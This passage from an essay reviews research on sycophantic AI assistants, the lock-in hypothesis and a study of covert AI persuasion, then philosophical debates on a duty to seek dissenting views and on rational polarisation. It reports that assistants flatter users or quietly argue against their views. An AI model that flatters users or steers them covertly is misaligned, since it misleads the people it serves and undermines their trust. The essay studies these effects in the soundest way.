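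Chatbots may encourage this habit. Jain and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Sharma, Liao and Xiao found that people searched more selectively when they used language models for political explanations. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten political topics and found that the models' stances shifted with the user's terminology, politically loaded premises and explicit statements of ideology.

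Over a long conversation with an AI assistant, one-sided questions could build on each other. Someone who asks why cycle lanes hurt shops may read about lost parking, and then ask how much trade shops lose when parking disappears. All the answers could be accurate and still leave out how many customers arrive by bike. People can also ask a search engine a series of one-sided questions, so a fair test would compare assistants with search engines over several weeks.

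### Which assistant people keep

Even if most assistants on the market are balanced, many users could end up with a flattering one if they drop assistants that disagree with them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of the same model. When asked which they would like to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic version over the neutral and challenging ones. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussing their opinions rated an objective assistant 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a very sycophantic one 4.47. The ordinary assistant's rating did not differ significantly from those of the sycophantic ones.

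These results don't contradict Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people don't want extra flattery, because the unpopular alternatives were again less agreeable than an ordinary assistant. According to LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, some companies now offer a menu of personality settings, so users can choose a more agreeable assistant without changing companies.

There is less evidence about assistants with an open political slant. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed an issue with a chatbot that opposed their view, reinforced it or presented both sides. Of those given the opposing chatbot, 59 percent changed their opinion, compared with 33 percent for the reinforcing one and 31 percent for the balanced one. A reinforcing assistant may therefore do harm mainly by replacing one that would have challenged its user. But the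 groups were small, and participants were assigned their chatbot. People who would choose a partisan assistant may well react differently.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Users and models may also influence each other. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that models learn people's beliefs and repeat them to users, who become more confident in them, and that models then learn from those users again. Eventually, a false belief may become so dominant that new evidence can hardly dislodge it.

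In one mathematical model, many users and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, every user makes a new, imperfect observation and shares the resulting belief with the AI, which combines everyone's beliefs and reports back. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it partly reflects their own earlier beliefs. They therefore count the same evidence twice and pass their inflated confidence back to the AI.

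Let *N* be the number of users plus the AI, λ₁ the weight that the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI's. If every user holds one unit of confidence, the AI gains (*N* − 1)λ₁ units, and each user gets back (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. Lock-in occurs if

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, each unit returns as a quarter of a unit, so the echo fades. If both weights are 0.2 instead, each unit returns as four, so the echo grows every round and soon outweighs anything users observe for themselves.

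Qiu and colleagues call this a weak condition, because even small weights satisfy it when there are many users. But this holds only if the AI adds up its users' confidence. If it averaged their beliefs instead, giving each of a million users a millionth of the weight, lock-in would require users to trust the AI more than their own judgement. The theorem also implies only that the group will miss the exact truth. In the model, users' early errors are independent and largely cancel out, so a large group could lock in an answer that is nearly right.

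The researchers also simulated 100 people consulting an authority that drew its views from theirs. On all four topics tested, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions became more extreme and gathered near one end of the scale, and disagreement almost vanished. However, the same small language model played both the people and the authority, and the simulation introduced no new evidence.

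Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that real users had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as the hypothesis predicts. Among the heaviest users, all six measures of variety showed an effect in the same direction, but only two of the effects were statistically significant.

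This is weak evidence for lock-in. Three dates are too few to rule out many other explanations, and the concepts people type are a poor measure of what they believe. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help with a sermon has not necessarily become more religious. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as early-stage and call for randomised experiments.

Lock-in would also make a whole population more alike, which is the opposite of a growing partisan gap. Gârbacea also lists lock-in as a risk of personalised models, but thinks limits on how far a model may adapt can manage it. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. If liberals and conservatives used different assistants, and each company trained its model on its own users, the same loop could entrench two opposed views.

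### Experiments lasting days or weeks

In the longest direct test of flattery covered here, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant, for three weeks. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it in twelve sessions. Their certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over time, and it was no higher with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. Flattery also did not lead people to rate themselves further above average, although it had in Rathje and colleagues' study of single conversations.

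People's sense that the assistant understood them did grow. By the end, users of the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral version (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with other people. People who consult friends less may lose a source of disagreement. However, the experiment did not cover politics, and the assistants kept no memory between sessions.

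In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) assigned 992 people to a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one that used a profile from a survey, or one with neither. People talked to the chatbot about relationships over five days. Changes in how close they felt to it, and in how useful and competent they found it, came mostly from repeated use, not personalisation. This is some reason to doubt that memory greatly changes the experience, but five days gave the chatbot little time to build up a memory.

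The longest experiment tested persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people an assistant for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation on the topic. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

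One reason is that political subjects seldom came up. Even with extra prompts to discuss the economy, four in ten of those users never saw basic income mentioned. Abortion came up in 0.04 percent of conversations and immigration in 0.3 percent. This limits how far an ordinary assistant can either harden political opinions or bring opposed users together, though the limit matters less for people who regularly discuss politics with one. A passing remark against someone's view is also quite different from steady agreement with it.

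None of these three experiments reported whether opposed users grew further apart. Two other projects measure polarisation, using chatbots that play partisans. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) includes a longitudinal experiment, and *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports an experiment in two waves. However, talking to a chatbot that speaks as a member of the other party is a kind of contact between opponents, and may have little in common with using an assistant that adapts to its user.

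### What a long-term test would need

A direct test would randomly assign people to an ordinary assistant with memory on, the same assistant with memory off, or no assistant, and measure their opinions monthly for at least six months. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of memory, and comparing them with the third would show whether using an assistant moves opposed users together or apart. People in the third group would have to avoid all AI assistants, so researchers would probably need to pay them and check that they complied.

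Participants should be new users where possible, because the effects of earlier use may persist. On X, turning the feed's ranking off did not reverse the effects of turning it on, and wiping an assistant's memory may likewise not change the views of someone it has agreed with for two years. Participants should ask their own questions, because assigned topics would remove one of the main ways opinions might drift. Letting a random half of the assistant users choose their assistant's personality would also test whether choice matters.

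The sample would have to be large. About 5.75 percent of American conversations with Claude touch on politics, public policy or social issues, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have about fifteen on these subjects in six months. An experiment as precise as theirs could reliably detect an average shift of about 0.05 SD, but splitting participants into more groups would require more participants. Recruiting people who often discuss politics with an assistant would make an effect easier to find, though the result might not apply to everyone else.

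## The case for a duty to seek dissenting views

What people see in a feed or hear from an assistant depends partly on their own choices, such as whom they follow, how they phrase a question and whether they keep an assistant that disagrees with them. If these choices shield their beliefs from challenge, perhaps they ought to choose differently. Philosophers who defend a duty to seek out dissent disagree about its basis. Some think that people who avoid opposing views reason badly, while others think that such people may reason well but wrong the people affected by their votes.

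### Mill's arguments

The best-known arguments for seeking out dissenting views are in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. He mainly wanted to show that neither the state nor public opinion should silence anyone, but many of his reasons concern what people lose when they don't hear an opinion. They lose much the same when the opinion is freely available but they never look for it.

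An unpopular opinion may be true, and people who refuse to hear it because they are sure it is false are assuming that they cannot be wrong. Mill's example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered one of the wisest and gentlest rulers in history. Marcus Aurelius persecuted Christians because he believed that their religion would tear society apart. Mill argued that people should not trust their own judgement that far unless they think they are wiser than Marcus Aurelius.

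Mill thought that, more often, each side has part of the truth. In the eighteenth century, educated Europeans admired civilisation and science almost without reservation, and Jean-Jacques Rousseau attacked both. Mill thought that Rousseau was further from the truth overall but understood the value of a simple life, which his opponents had forgotten.

If nobody challenges a belief, even a completely true one, the people who hold it can't explain why it is right and may eventually forget what it means. Mill observed that the Christians of his day professed to believe that the poor are blessed, but lived as if they had never heard of the idea. On this argument, someone who is right about vaccines but has only talked to people who agree doesn't fully understand why she is right, and may not be able to answer a friend who asks about side effects.

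Mill also argued that students need to hear objections from people who believe them and do their utmost to defend them. Students who hear objections only from their own teachers, with a rebuttal attached, will not feel their full force. An assistant that lists the arguments on the other side falls short of this because it has no stake in the matter and will supply the rebuttals as soon as the user asks. But where no real opponents exist, Mill recommended inventing the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could make, and an assistant could do that well.

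Mill conceded that free discussion often makes committed partisans more extreme, and thought that it benefited calmer bystanders instead. If he was right, hearing opponents helps partisans least, even though they seem to need it most. The Republicans who moved to the right after Bail and colleagues paid them to follow a liberal Twitter account fit his description of partisans.

### The value of free evidence

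In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good gave a more precise reason to look for evidence. He proved that looking at free evidence before making a decision never lowers the decision's expected value. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

Whatever the evidence turns out to be, you can still do what you would have done without it. You will change your plan only if something else now looks better. In symbols,

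Σₖ p(eₖ) × maxᵢ EU(Aᵢ | eₖ) ≥ maxᵢ EU(Aᵢ)

The right side is the expected value of the best available act, *A*, if you choose now. The left side is the average value of the best act after each possible piece of evidence, *e*, weighted by how likely that evidence is.

Suppose a city council is considering a policy that has a 60 percent chance of working. Adopting it is worth +1 if it works and −1 if it fails, and rejecting it is worth 0. Adopting it now has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. The council could first run a free test that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether or not the policy works. Over 100 such policies, the results would be:

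| | Policy works | Policy fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test approves | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| Test rejects | 12 | 32 | 44 |

A council that adopts only the 56 approved policies gains 48 and loses 8, for a net gain of 40, or 0.40 per policy tested. The test therefore doubles the value of the choice, even though it rejects 12 good policies.

A well-informed opponent can serve as such a test. If the opponent objects to most bad policies and few good ones, the council should listen, even though some objections will be mistaken. But the council gains nothing from an opponent who objects to everything, because the objections don't depend on whether the policy works. It would also gain nothing from a test that is 55 percent accurate, because a rejected policy would still be slightly more likely to work than to fail, so the council would adopt it anyway.

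#### When the theorem fails

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim, because the proof depends on several assumptions. One is that gathering the evidence involves no expense, lost time or distress. The council in the example should give up at most 0.20 for its test. Another is that looking for evidence doesn't change the facts that matter, but asking a neighbour whether he minds your plan for an extension may give him the idea of objecting.

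The assumption most relevant to feeds and assistants is that people correctly interpret what they find. Suppose a councillor happens to voice doubts about the policy to an assistant that agrees with whatever she says. If she mistakes its reply for the result of a test that is 80 percent accurate, her confidence that the policy will work falls from 60 to 27 percent. She then votes against it and gets 0, whereas she would have got 0.20 if she hadn't asked.

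Good's theorem also gives people little reason to study questions that their own decisions won't affect. A single vote almost never decides an election, so most voters would personally gain next to nothing from understanding trade policy better. If they still have a duty to hear both sides, that duty must rest on something else.

### Accurate news that still misleads

Worsnip argues in *The Obligation to Diversify One's Sources* that it is wrong to get one's news only or overwhelmingly from outlets that share one's politics. His argument would hold even if none of these outlets ever published anything false.

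Journalists can't report everything, so they have to decide what matters. One editor may lead with an accident that killed two people nearby, and another with a bomb that killed a hundred people abroad. Worsnip doesn't call that bias, because every editor must make such judgements. Journalists are biased, in his view, when they play down a story because it is awkward for their side. After the Brexit referendum, for example, he thinks left-leaning British papers gave the fall in the pound far more prominence than its later recovery, while right-leaning ones left out news that made leaving the European Union look bad.

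Suppose there are ten true stories about rent control, five favourable and five unfavourable. Each of two newspapers runs the five that suit its politics and two of the others. Someone who reads only one paper will see five stories on one side and two on the other, and a fact-checker would find no errors in them. If she read the same number of stories but took about half from each paper, she would see a roughly even mix.

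She might try to correct for the slant instead, but she would have to know about it. Worsnip adapts an example from the philosopher Roger White, in which you arrive at a party of economists who all expect interest rates to rise. Someone at the door had asked each guest for a forecast and shot those who didn't expect a rise. If you learn this, you should give the guests' agreement much less weight, but if you don't, you have no reason to discount it. People who filter their own news often don't realise how much they are filtering it, and even those who do can't tell exactly what they have missed.

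Worsnip also considers the advice to read only unbiased outlets. If "unbiased" means giving every side a hearing, such outlets will make settled science look uncertain, which is the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's complaint about "balanced" reporting on climate change. If it means accurate, everyone will conclude that the outlets they already agree with are the unbiased ones.

He does not ask much of people. They can spend as much time on the news as before, as long as they divide it among outlets with different politics. They needn't read every outlet, or any that they have good reason to think factually unreliable, though he suspects that people exaggerate how unreliable the other side's news is. He also thinks reading the front page of one reputable outlet is better than following links on social media, because friends and ranking software have filtered those links a second and sometimes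 a third time. Gauthier and colleagues' figures for X support this view, since the ranked feed contained far fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological one.

People can also meet this duty while using a one-sided platform. The Prindle Institute's *A Duty to Pop?* argues that people on networks such as Bluesky, whose users lean to one side politically, can solve the problem by getting information elsewhere.

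In *Echo Chambers, Fake News, and Social Epistemology*, Jennifer Lackey disagrees that relying on a single source is a fault in itself. She argues that the problem with Donald Trump watching only Fox News and similar channels is that they are unreliable. She is right that one excellent source would be better than five bad ones. But if an outlet counts as reliable just because it rarely publishes falsehoods, its readers can still get a slanted picture. If it must also report whatever is important, readers must sometimes check other outlets to tell whether it is reliable.

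### Whether the duty is epistemic

A duty to seek dissent is one kind of duty to look for evidence. Richard Hall and Charles Johnson defended a general duty of this kind in 1998. According to Flores and Woodard's *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering*, Hall and Johnson derive it from a more basic duty to believe truths. Flores and Woodard find this implausibly strong. There are always more truths to learn, so anyone who took the duty literally could never stop looking for evidence.

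Many philosophers deny that people have an epistemic duty to seek dissenting views, meaning a duty that comes from the standards for knowledge and justified belief. Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, hold that whether a belief is justified depends on how well it fits the evidence the person has at the time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism* recounts Feldman's example of a professor on his way to see a *Star Wars* film. He believes it starts at 8:00 because yesterday's newspaper said so and films usually start at the same time every day. Today's newspaper, which he is holding, says 7:30, but he doesn't look. Feldman thinks the professor's belief is justified until he learns otherwise, and that whether he should have looked is a separate question.

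By the same reasoning, someone who reads only one newspaper may believe exactly what she should, given what she has read. Stewart Cohen, whom Flores and Woodard quote, thinks that demanding more of her would "conflate rationality with curiosity".

Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, thinks this leaves too much out. Her example is a person who spends an hour counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. To get the number right, she must ignore many other things she could learn from the street around her. The usual epistemic rules allow her to form any belief her evidence supports. But someone who wants an answer should also do what is necessary to find it, which here means not getting distracted. Friedman argues that this second rule is epistemic too, because people follow it to gain knowledge. She sees no good reason for epistemology to cover only the moment when someone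 forms a belief and not the search that led to it.

Her rule gives the case for seeking dissent only limited support. It applies only to people who want an answer, and many partisans think they already have one. Her example also suggests that good inquirers ignore a great deal. Falbo (2023) argues in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?* that rules of inquiry are practical rather than epistemic, a view evidentialists already held.

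Flores and Woodard want a duty that also applies to people who aren't curious. They argue that gathering evidence doesn't differ much from responding to it, which evidentialists agree is an epistemic matter. Both can take effort, and people's knowledge that they could check a second source is often at least as good as their knowledge of their own minds.

Flores and Woodard also point to how we criticise each other. They imagine Claire, who gets all her nutrition news from a website called Guup and accepts its advice to put coconut oil in her coffee. The advice happens to have scientific support, but Claire never checks. They expect us to trust her less about nutrition once we learn this, even if Guup is reasonably reliable. They take this loss of trust as a sign that she has broken an epistemic rule rather than a moral one, since we don't usually think less of people's beliefs because of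 their moral failings.

However, we also trust a faulty thermometer less, even though it hasn't broken any rules. Flores and Woodard therefore add that the loss of trust must come with a judgement that the person is at fault. An evidentialist can accept that Claire is at fault but insist that her fault is practical, so the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who already disagreed.

Evidentialists and defenders of a duty to seek evidence may not disagree much. *Justification, Responsibility, and a Duty to Acquire Evidence* keeps the evidentialist account of justified belief and adds a separate epistemic duty to acquire evidence. McWilliams (2023), in *Evidentialism and Epistemic Duties to Inquire*, argues that evidentialists already need such a duty, because people sometimes have to inquire before they fully possess the evidence they are supposed to follow.

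The duty may also be moral. Worsnip thinks it is both, because voting on one-sided evidence is reckless towards other people. Wrenn argues in *Why There are no Epistemic Duties* that all supposedly epistemic duties are really moral. Whether the duty is epistemic or moral makes little difference to someone deciding what to read, but it matters more when we criticise others. If the evidentialists are right, we can call a person who reads only her own side careless or unfair, but we can't call her beliefs unjustified for that reason alone.

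### How much the duty asks

Because nobody has time to hear every opponent on every question, many defenders of the duty compare it to charity. Philosophers call charity an imperfect duty because people ought to give something but may choose when, how much and to whom. Stapleford (2013) develops an account of this kind from Kant in *Imperfect epistemic duties and the justificational fecundity of evidence*. On such a view, someone may skip today's article against her position on tariffs, but she shouldn't skip every such article for twenty years. Deliberate avoidance is worse than neglect, and the Victorian mathematician William Clifford condemned people who stay away from books and company that might make them doubt (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Ethics of Belief*).

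Relying on experts reduces the burden further. Most people can't judge a dispute about the data from a vaccine trial, and would do better to find out whether specialists disagree. If nearly all of them agree, a campaigner's objections will seldom add much, because the specialists have probably considered them already. But experts can settle only part of most political disputes. Economists can estimate how much a carbon tax would cost poor households, but not how much it would be fair to ask them to pay.

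Some questions are also settled. Mill made an exception for mathematics because he thought all the arguments there were on one side, and he expected people to settle more questions as knowledge advanced. His only regret was that people would lose the understanding they gain from defending a belief, and he wanted teachers to find a substitute. A biology student may therefore benefit from working through the objections to evolution without having to treat it as an open question.

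People have more reason to look further when there are signs that their judgement is unreliable. *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check* defends a duty to check one's conclusions in such cases. One such sign is an assistant agreeing with everything a person has said for a month.

The most defensible version of the duty is therefore modest. People who hold firm views on a disputed question, and whose actions on it affect others, should occasionally make a reasonable effort to hear well-informed opponents in their own words and consider whether their own views are wrong. They should try harder when more is at stake, or when they have reason to think their usual sources leave things out. They may stop when looking further is unlikely to change what they think or do. They don't have to give both sides equal time, and it may be reasonable to ignore a particular dissenter.

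### Individuals and groups

A group can consider both sides of a question even if few of its members do. A newspaper can do this with a socialist columnist and a conservative one who never read each other, as long as the editor reads both. In *The Duty to Object* (2018), a paper on the duty to speak up when someone says something false, Lackey rejects a key part of a collective account of imperfect duties but defends its general approach.

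The philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer simulations to show that a community can learn better when its members don't all share their evidence quickly. In his 2007 model, scientists choose between an established method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each round, they use the method they think is better, then revise their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.

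Suppose the new method is better but happens to do badly in the first few trials. If all the scientists see those results, they may all abandon it, and then nobody will produce the evidence that would correct the mistake. If each scientist hears from only two colleagues, some will probably miss the bad news and keep testing the method. In Zollman's simulations, communities where everyone shared all their results reached agreement faster, but settled on the worse method more often.

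He later suggested that something similar had happened in research on stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers gave up on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that limited sharing improves accuracy only when the problem is hard, for instance because the two methods are almost equally good or the scientists run few trials. On easier problems, it mostly slows the community down. The scientists in Zollman's model also change their minds when they see good evidence, and results gradually spread through the whole network. Two political camps that distrust each other would benefit much less from being separated.

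His result still counts against telling everyone to consult an idea's critics straight away. A community may need a few people who stay with an unpopular idea for longer than the evidence seems to justify. Mill likewise thought that one-sided defenders of an unpopular view are useful as long as the popular view is one-sided too. Some people can reasonably specialise in this way, provided that decision-makers hear from all of them.

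In an election, however, voters make the decision, so they can't rely entirely on others to listen to dissenting views. But they can only choose among sources they know about, and they can't easily tell what a feed or an assistant has left out. *Misinformation and the Limits of Individual Responsibility* (Millar, 2021) raises a similar problem about false stories on social media. The companies that design feeds and assistants may owe their users some help.

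## The case that ignoring dissent can be reasonable

If you know that your car is in the car park, any evidence that it isn't there must be misleading. It seems sensible to ignore misleading evidence, so perhaps you may ignore anyone who tells you the car has gone. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised this puzzle about dogmatism in a lecture in the early 1970s. It is a problem for any claim that people have a duty to seek dissent, because those who know they are right would appear to be exempt.

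Some people do reason like this. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, Kelly (2008) repeats the American philosopher C. S. Peirce's story about a friend who begged him not to read a certain newspaper. The friend argued that Peirce already accepted the truth about free trade and that the paper might trick him into believing something false.

Gilbert Harman gave the standard reply in 1973, that new evidence can change what you know. Biro (2022), in *"Dogmatism" and Dogmatism*, discusses an example in which Doug reports seeing a car just like yours being towed away. Before Doug spoke, you knew that any such report would be misleading. Once he has spoken, you may no longer be justified in believing that your car is still there, in which case you can't use that belief to dismiss his report.

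Kelly adds that a dogmatist's opinions would depend on accidents of timing. If two equally reliable experts disagreed, he would believe whichever one he consulted first, even if he went to her first because her office was closer.

Biro thinks the puzzle starts in the wrong place, because people can only act on what they think they know, and they are sometimes wrong about that. In his view, how you should respond to Doug depends on how reliable he is. If he is usually reliable, you should go and look. If he is a prankster, and you are sure you parked legally, you can ignore him without being dogmatic. Baumann is stricter, arguing in *Knowledge and Dogmatism* that knowledge never justifies ignoring evidence. Biro's view, which makes trust more important than certainty, seems closer to how sensible people behave.

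### Looking harder at hostile evidence

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Both groups thought the study that agreed with them was better, and both reported that the reading had strengthened their original view.

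The experiment's main result is less secure than its fame suggests. Lord and his colleagues asked students how their opinions had changed, and people are poor judges of that. Later researchers who compared opinions before and after often found little polarisation. In 2020 Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock published three large survey experiments, one of them on the death penalty, in which supporters and opponents generally moved in the same direction when they read the same evidence. People seem to rate studies more favourably when they agree with the findings, but this doesn't usually move their opinions further apart.

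Kelly points out that people in these experiments examine the study they dislike more closely than the other one, rather than ignoring it, and that many of the flaws they find are real. He imagines Cebes, a character in Plato, resisting Socrates' argument that the soul is immortal. Cebes would be dogmatic if he reasoned only that the conclusion is false and so the argument must be flawed. But his suspicion might instead make him examine the argument carefully enough to notice that Socrates has used a word in two senses. That objection is good even though Cebes would have missed it if he had liked the conclusion.

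People also look harder for other explanations of facts that conflict with their views. If a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour, a supporter may credit the death penalty and look no further. An opponent may keep thinking and realise that the state is also richer. She should then treat the murder figures as weaker evidence than the supporter does, because he hasn't thought of that explanation. Kelly notes that scientists likewise spend most of their effort on results that don't fit their theories, and few people call them irrational for it.

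Scrutinising only the opposing evidence can drive people apart, even if all their criticisms are correct. Suppose there are five equally good studies on each side, and a careful reader would find a serious flaw in three of every five. Someone who scrutinises only the studies that oppose her view will end up with five studies for it and two against. An opponent who does the same will end up with the reverse.

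Kelly doesn't think this excuses everyone. If a friend tells you only bad things about a man called Leopold, your low opinion of him is reasonable until you learn that the friend left out the good things. Similarly, people who know that they scrutinise one side harder should lower their confidence. The reader in the calculation should assume that about three of her five favourable studies have flaws she hasn't looked for, which would bring the count back to two against two. Kelly's defence therefore applies mainly to people who have never heard of the effect.

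### Ambiguous evidence

Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, argues that people can predict their own polarisation and still be rational. One of his examples is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who was choosing between Harvard and Oxford in 1961. Most Oxford students accepted a distinction in the philosophy of language that most Harvard students rejected. Cohen had no opinion on it, but could have predicted the opinion he would form at each university.

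Standard Bayesian theory forbids this. In symbols,

P(q) = E[P̃(q)]

Here P(q) is your present confidence in a claim, and the right side is the average confidence you expect to have after rationally considering new evidence. If you expect to be more confident tomorrow, you should be more confident today. In many models, ideal reasoners' opinions move further apart, for example because they disagree about how reliable a source is. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) attributes the apparent conflicts in this literature largely to differing definitions. But Dorst points out that in the standard models, nobody can predict which way her own opinion will shift.

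He thinks the rule fails when evidence is ambiguous, that is, when it is rational to be unsure how to respond to it. In his example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string such as P_A_ET can be completed to make a word (here, "planet"). A coin toss has decided whether she gets a string with a solution (heads) or one without (tails). If she finds a word, she can be certain that the coin landed heads, but if she doesn't, she may wonder whether she has missed something obvious.

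Dorst assumes that when a string has a solution, she finds it half the time. Dorst also assumes that these strings look slightly more like words, and that she partly picks up on this without being sure that she has.

| What happens | Share of puzzles | Confidence in heads, standard theory | Confidence in heads, Dorst |
|---|---|---|---|
| She finds a word | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| She misses a word | 25% | 33% | 67% |
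| There is no word | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Average | | 50% | 58% |

Dorst's version of Haley is never less accurate than the standard one, and is more accurate whenever she misses a word. Yet her average confidence rises from 50 to 58 percent, and she can predict this rise. After hundreds of puzzles, each with its own coin, she will be almost certain that more than half of the coins landed heads. Someone whose strings have solutions only when the coin lands tails will become almost certain of the opposite. Dorst gets this result over many puzzles only by assuming that Haley forgets each string afterwards, and that a rational update needs to improve her expected accuracy only on the questions she should care about.

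He tested the single-puzzle effect on 250 people, 25 of whom he excluded for failing attention checks. Everyone got evidence about four coin tosses. Among those who did word puzzles, final average confidence in heads was 57.7 percent for people whose strings had solutions when the coin landed heads and 36.3 percent for people whose strings had solutions when it landed tails. Others saw marbles drawn from urns, which was sometimes weak evidence but had a clear meaning. The gap between the two urn groups was much smaller, 54.6 against 48.1 percent.

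So word puzzles do push people apart, but it is less clear that they do so for the reason Dorst gives. His model predicts that people who find no word will be more confident that one exists when it does. Their confidence was 42 percent when there was a word and 39 percent when there wasn't, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.13). The prediction held only after he made an unplanned change, counting people as having found a word only if they reported complete certainty. That change puts people who found a word but reported, say, 90 percent confidence in the group that found none, which would tend to produce the predicted difference even if his model were wrong.

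Looking for a flaw in an argument is like looking for a word, because if you find one, you know what to think, but if you don't, you may have missed it. Dorst suggests that liberals and conservatives each get better at spotting flaws in the other side's arguments, so they become more accurate on different questions and disagree more on the large ones. He therefore rejects Kelly's view that people who knowingly scrutinise one side harder must correct for it. But he concedes that someone choosing a lifelong policy would expect to be more accurate if she scrutinised both sides equally.

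#### The objection from standard theory

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the ambiguity disappears once we say exactly what Haley observes. She either notices that the string looks like a word or doesn't, and she can decide beforehand how much each observation should change her confidence. If her confidence still drifts in a predictable direction, she has made an error, though perhaps an understandable one.

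A commenter adds that a gambler could exploit Haley by buying a bet on heads now and arranging to buy a bet on tails later, at the lower price she expects to accept then. Dorst denies that his updates allow a guaranteed loss, and with the numbers in the table he seems to be right. A gambler who pays 50 cents for a $1 bet on heads, and then buys a $1 bet on tails at whatever price matches Haley's confidence, loses money whenever there is no word, which is half the time. But he comes out about 8 cents ahead on average, and Haley could work that out in advance, which is awkward for the claim that she is rational.

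Both sides accept that real people's views drift predictably, but they disagree about whether to call this rational. For someone deciding what to read, Dorst's concession about lifelong policies may matter more than that disagreement. If you can foresee that a habit will mislead you, you have a reason to change it, even if each step seems reasonable when you take it.

### Limited memory

In *Rational social and political polarization*, Singer, Bramson and colleagues (2018) offer a simpler explanation: people can't remember everything they hear. They simulated groups of 50 people discussing a yes-or-no question, such as whether a defendant is guilty. There were 500 possible reasons of varying strength, and each person believed the answer that the reasons she remembered favoured on balance. In every round, one person shared a reason with everyone. In some simulations, each person also learned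 a reason from outside the group every round.

Most of the simulated people could remember only seven reasons, so they had to forget one whenever they learned an eighth. The researchers compared three ways of choosing which reason to forget, and also simulated people with unlimited memory.

| What people forget | Average rounds until all share the same reasons | With outside information |
|---|---|---|
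| Nothing | 61,291 | 372 |
| A random reason | 3,633 | Never |
| The weakest reason | 794 | 140 |
| The weakest reason against their overall view | Almost never | Never |

Simulated people who forgot reasons at random moved between opinions when they had outside information, but did not form camps. Those who forgot the weakest opposing reason usually split into two camps, each of which came to share reasons for its own side. All 1,000 of these groups split when they had outside information. Polarisation was also common when people could remember 50 reasons out of 100. Singer told Penn Today that groups can polarise even if everyone is sincerely taking in what the others say (*Polarization can happen even when rational people listen to each other*).

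Singer and colleagues argue that forgetting opposing reasons is rational because the obvious alternative, forgetting the weakest reason, can be self-defeating. For example, Ada can remember only four reasons. She has two for a claim, with strengths 6 and 7, and two against it, with strengths 6 and 8, so she narrowly rejects it. She then hears a new reason for the claim, with strength 5, and her evidence now supports it by 18 to 14. But if she forgets the weakest reason, the new one, she will go back to rejecting the claim even though she can see that her full evidence supports it.

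If she forgets the weaker opposing reason instead, she keeps the right conclusion, but the balance is now 18 to 8, so her support for the claim rises from 4 to 10 without any new evidence. The main weakness of the argument is that the rule protects Ada from changing sides by mistake but makes her more confident than her evidence allows. Dorst makes a related criticism of memory models in general, which is that people in them lose information about the question on which they polarise. Ada could avoid much of the problem by remembering that the total was 4, though she might then count a reason twice if she heard it again.

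The simulated people also can't criticise each other's reasoning, which real people do constantly. Singer and colleagues claim only to show how rational people could polarise. Still, their model makes it easier to understand why someone who has listened fairly to the other side for years can be unable to recall a single good argument it made.

### Evidence from people you distrust

Neither Dorst nor Singer's group has to assume that people distrust the other side, but in politics people often do. A reader who is 80 percent confident that a new tram line will reduce traffic sees a newspaper story arguing that it won't. How much she should change her confidence depends on how often she thinks the paper would print such a story when its claim is true and how often when it is false.

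| Her opinion of the newspaper | Chance of the story if the tram won't help | Chance of the story if it will | Her confidence in the tram afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
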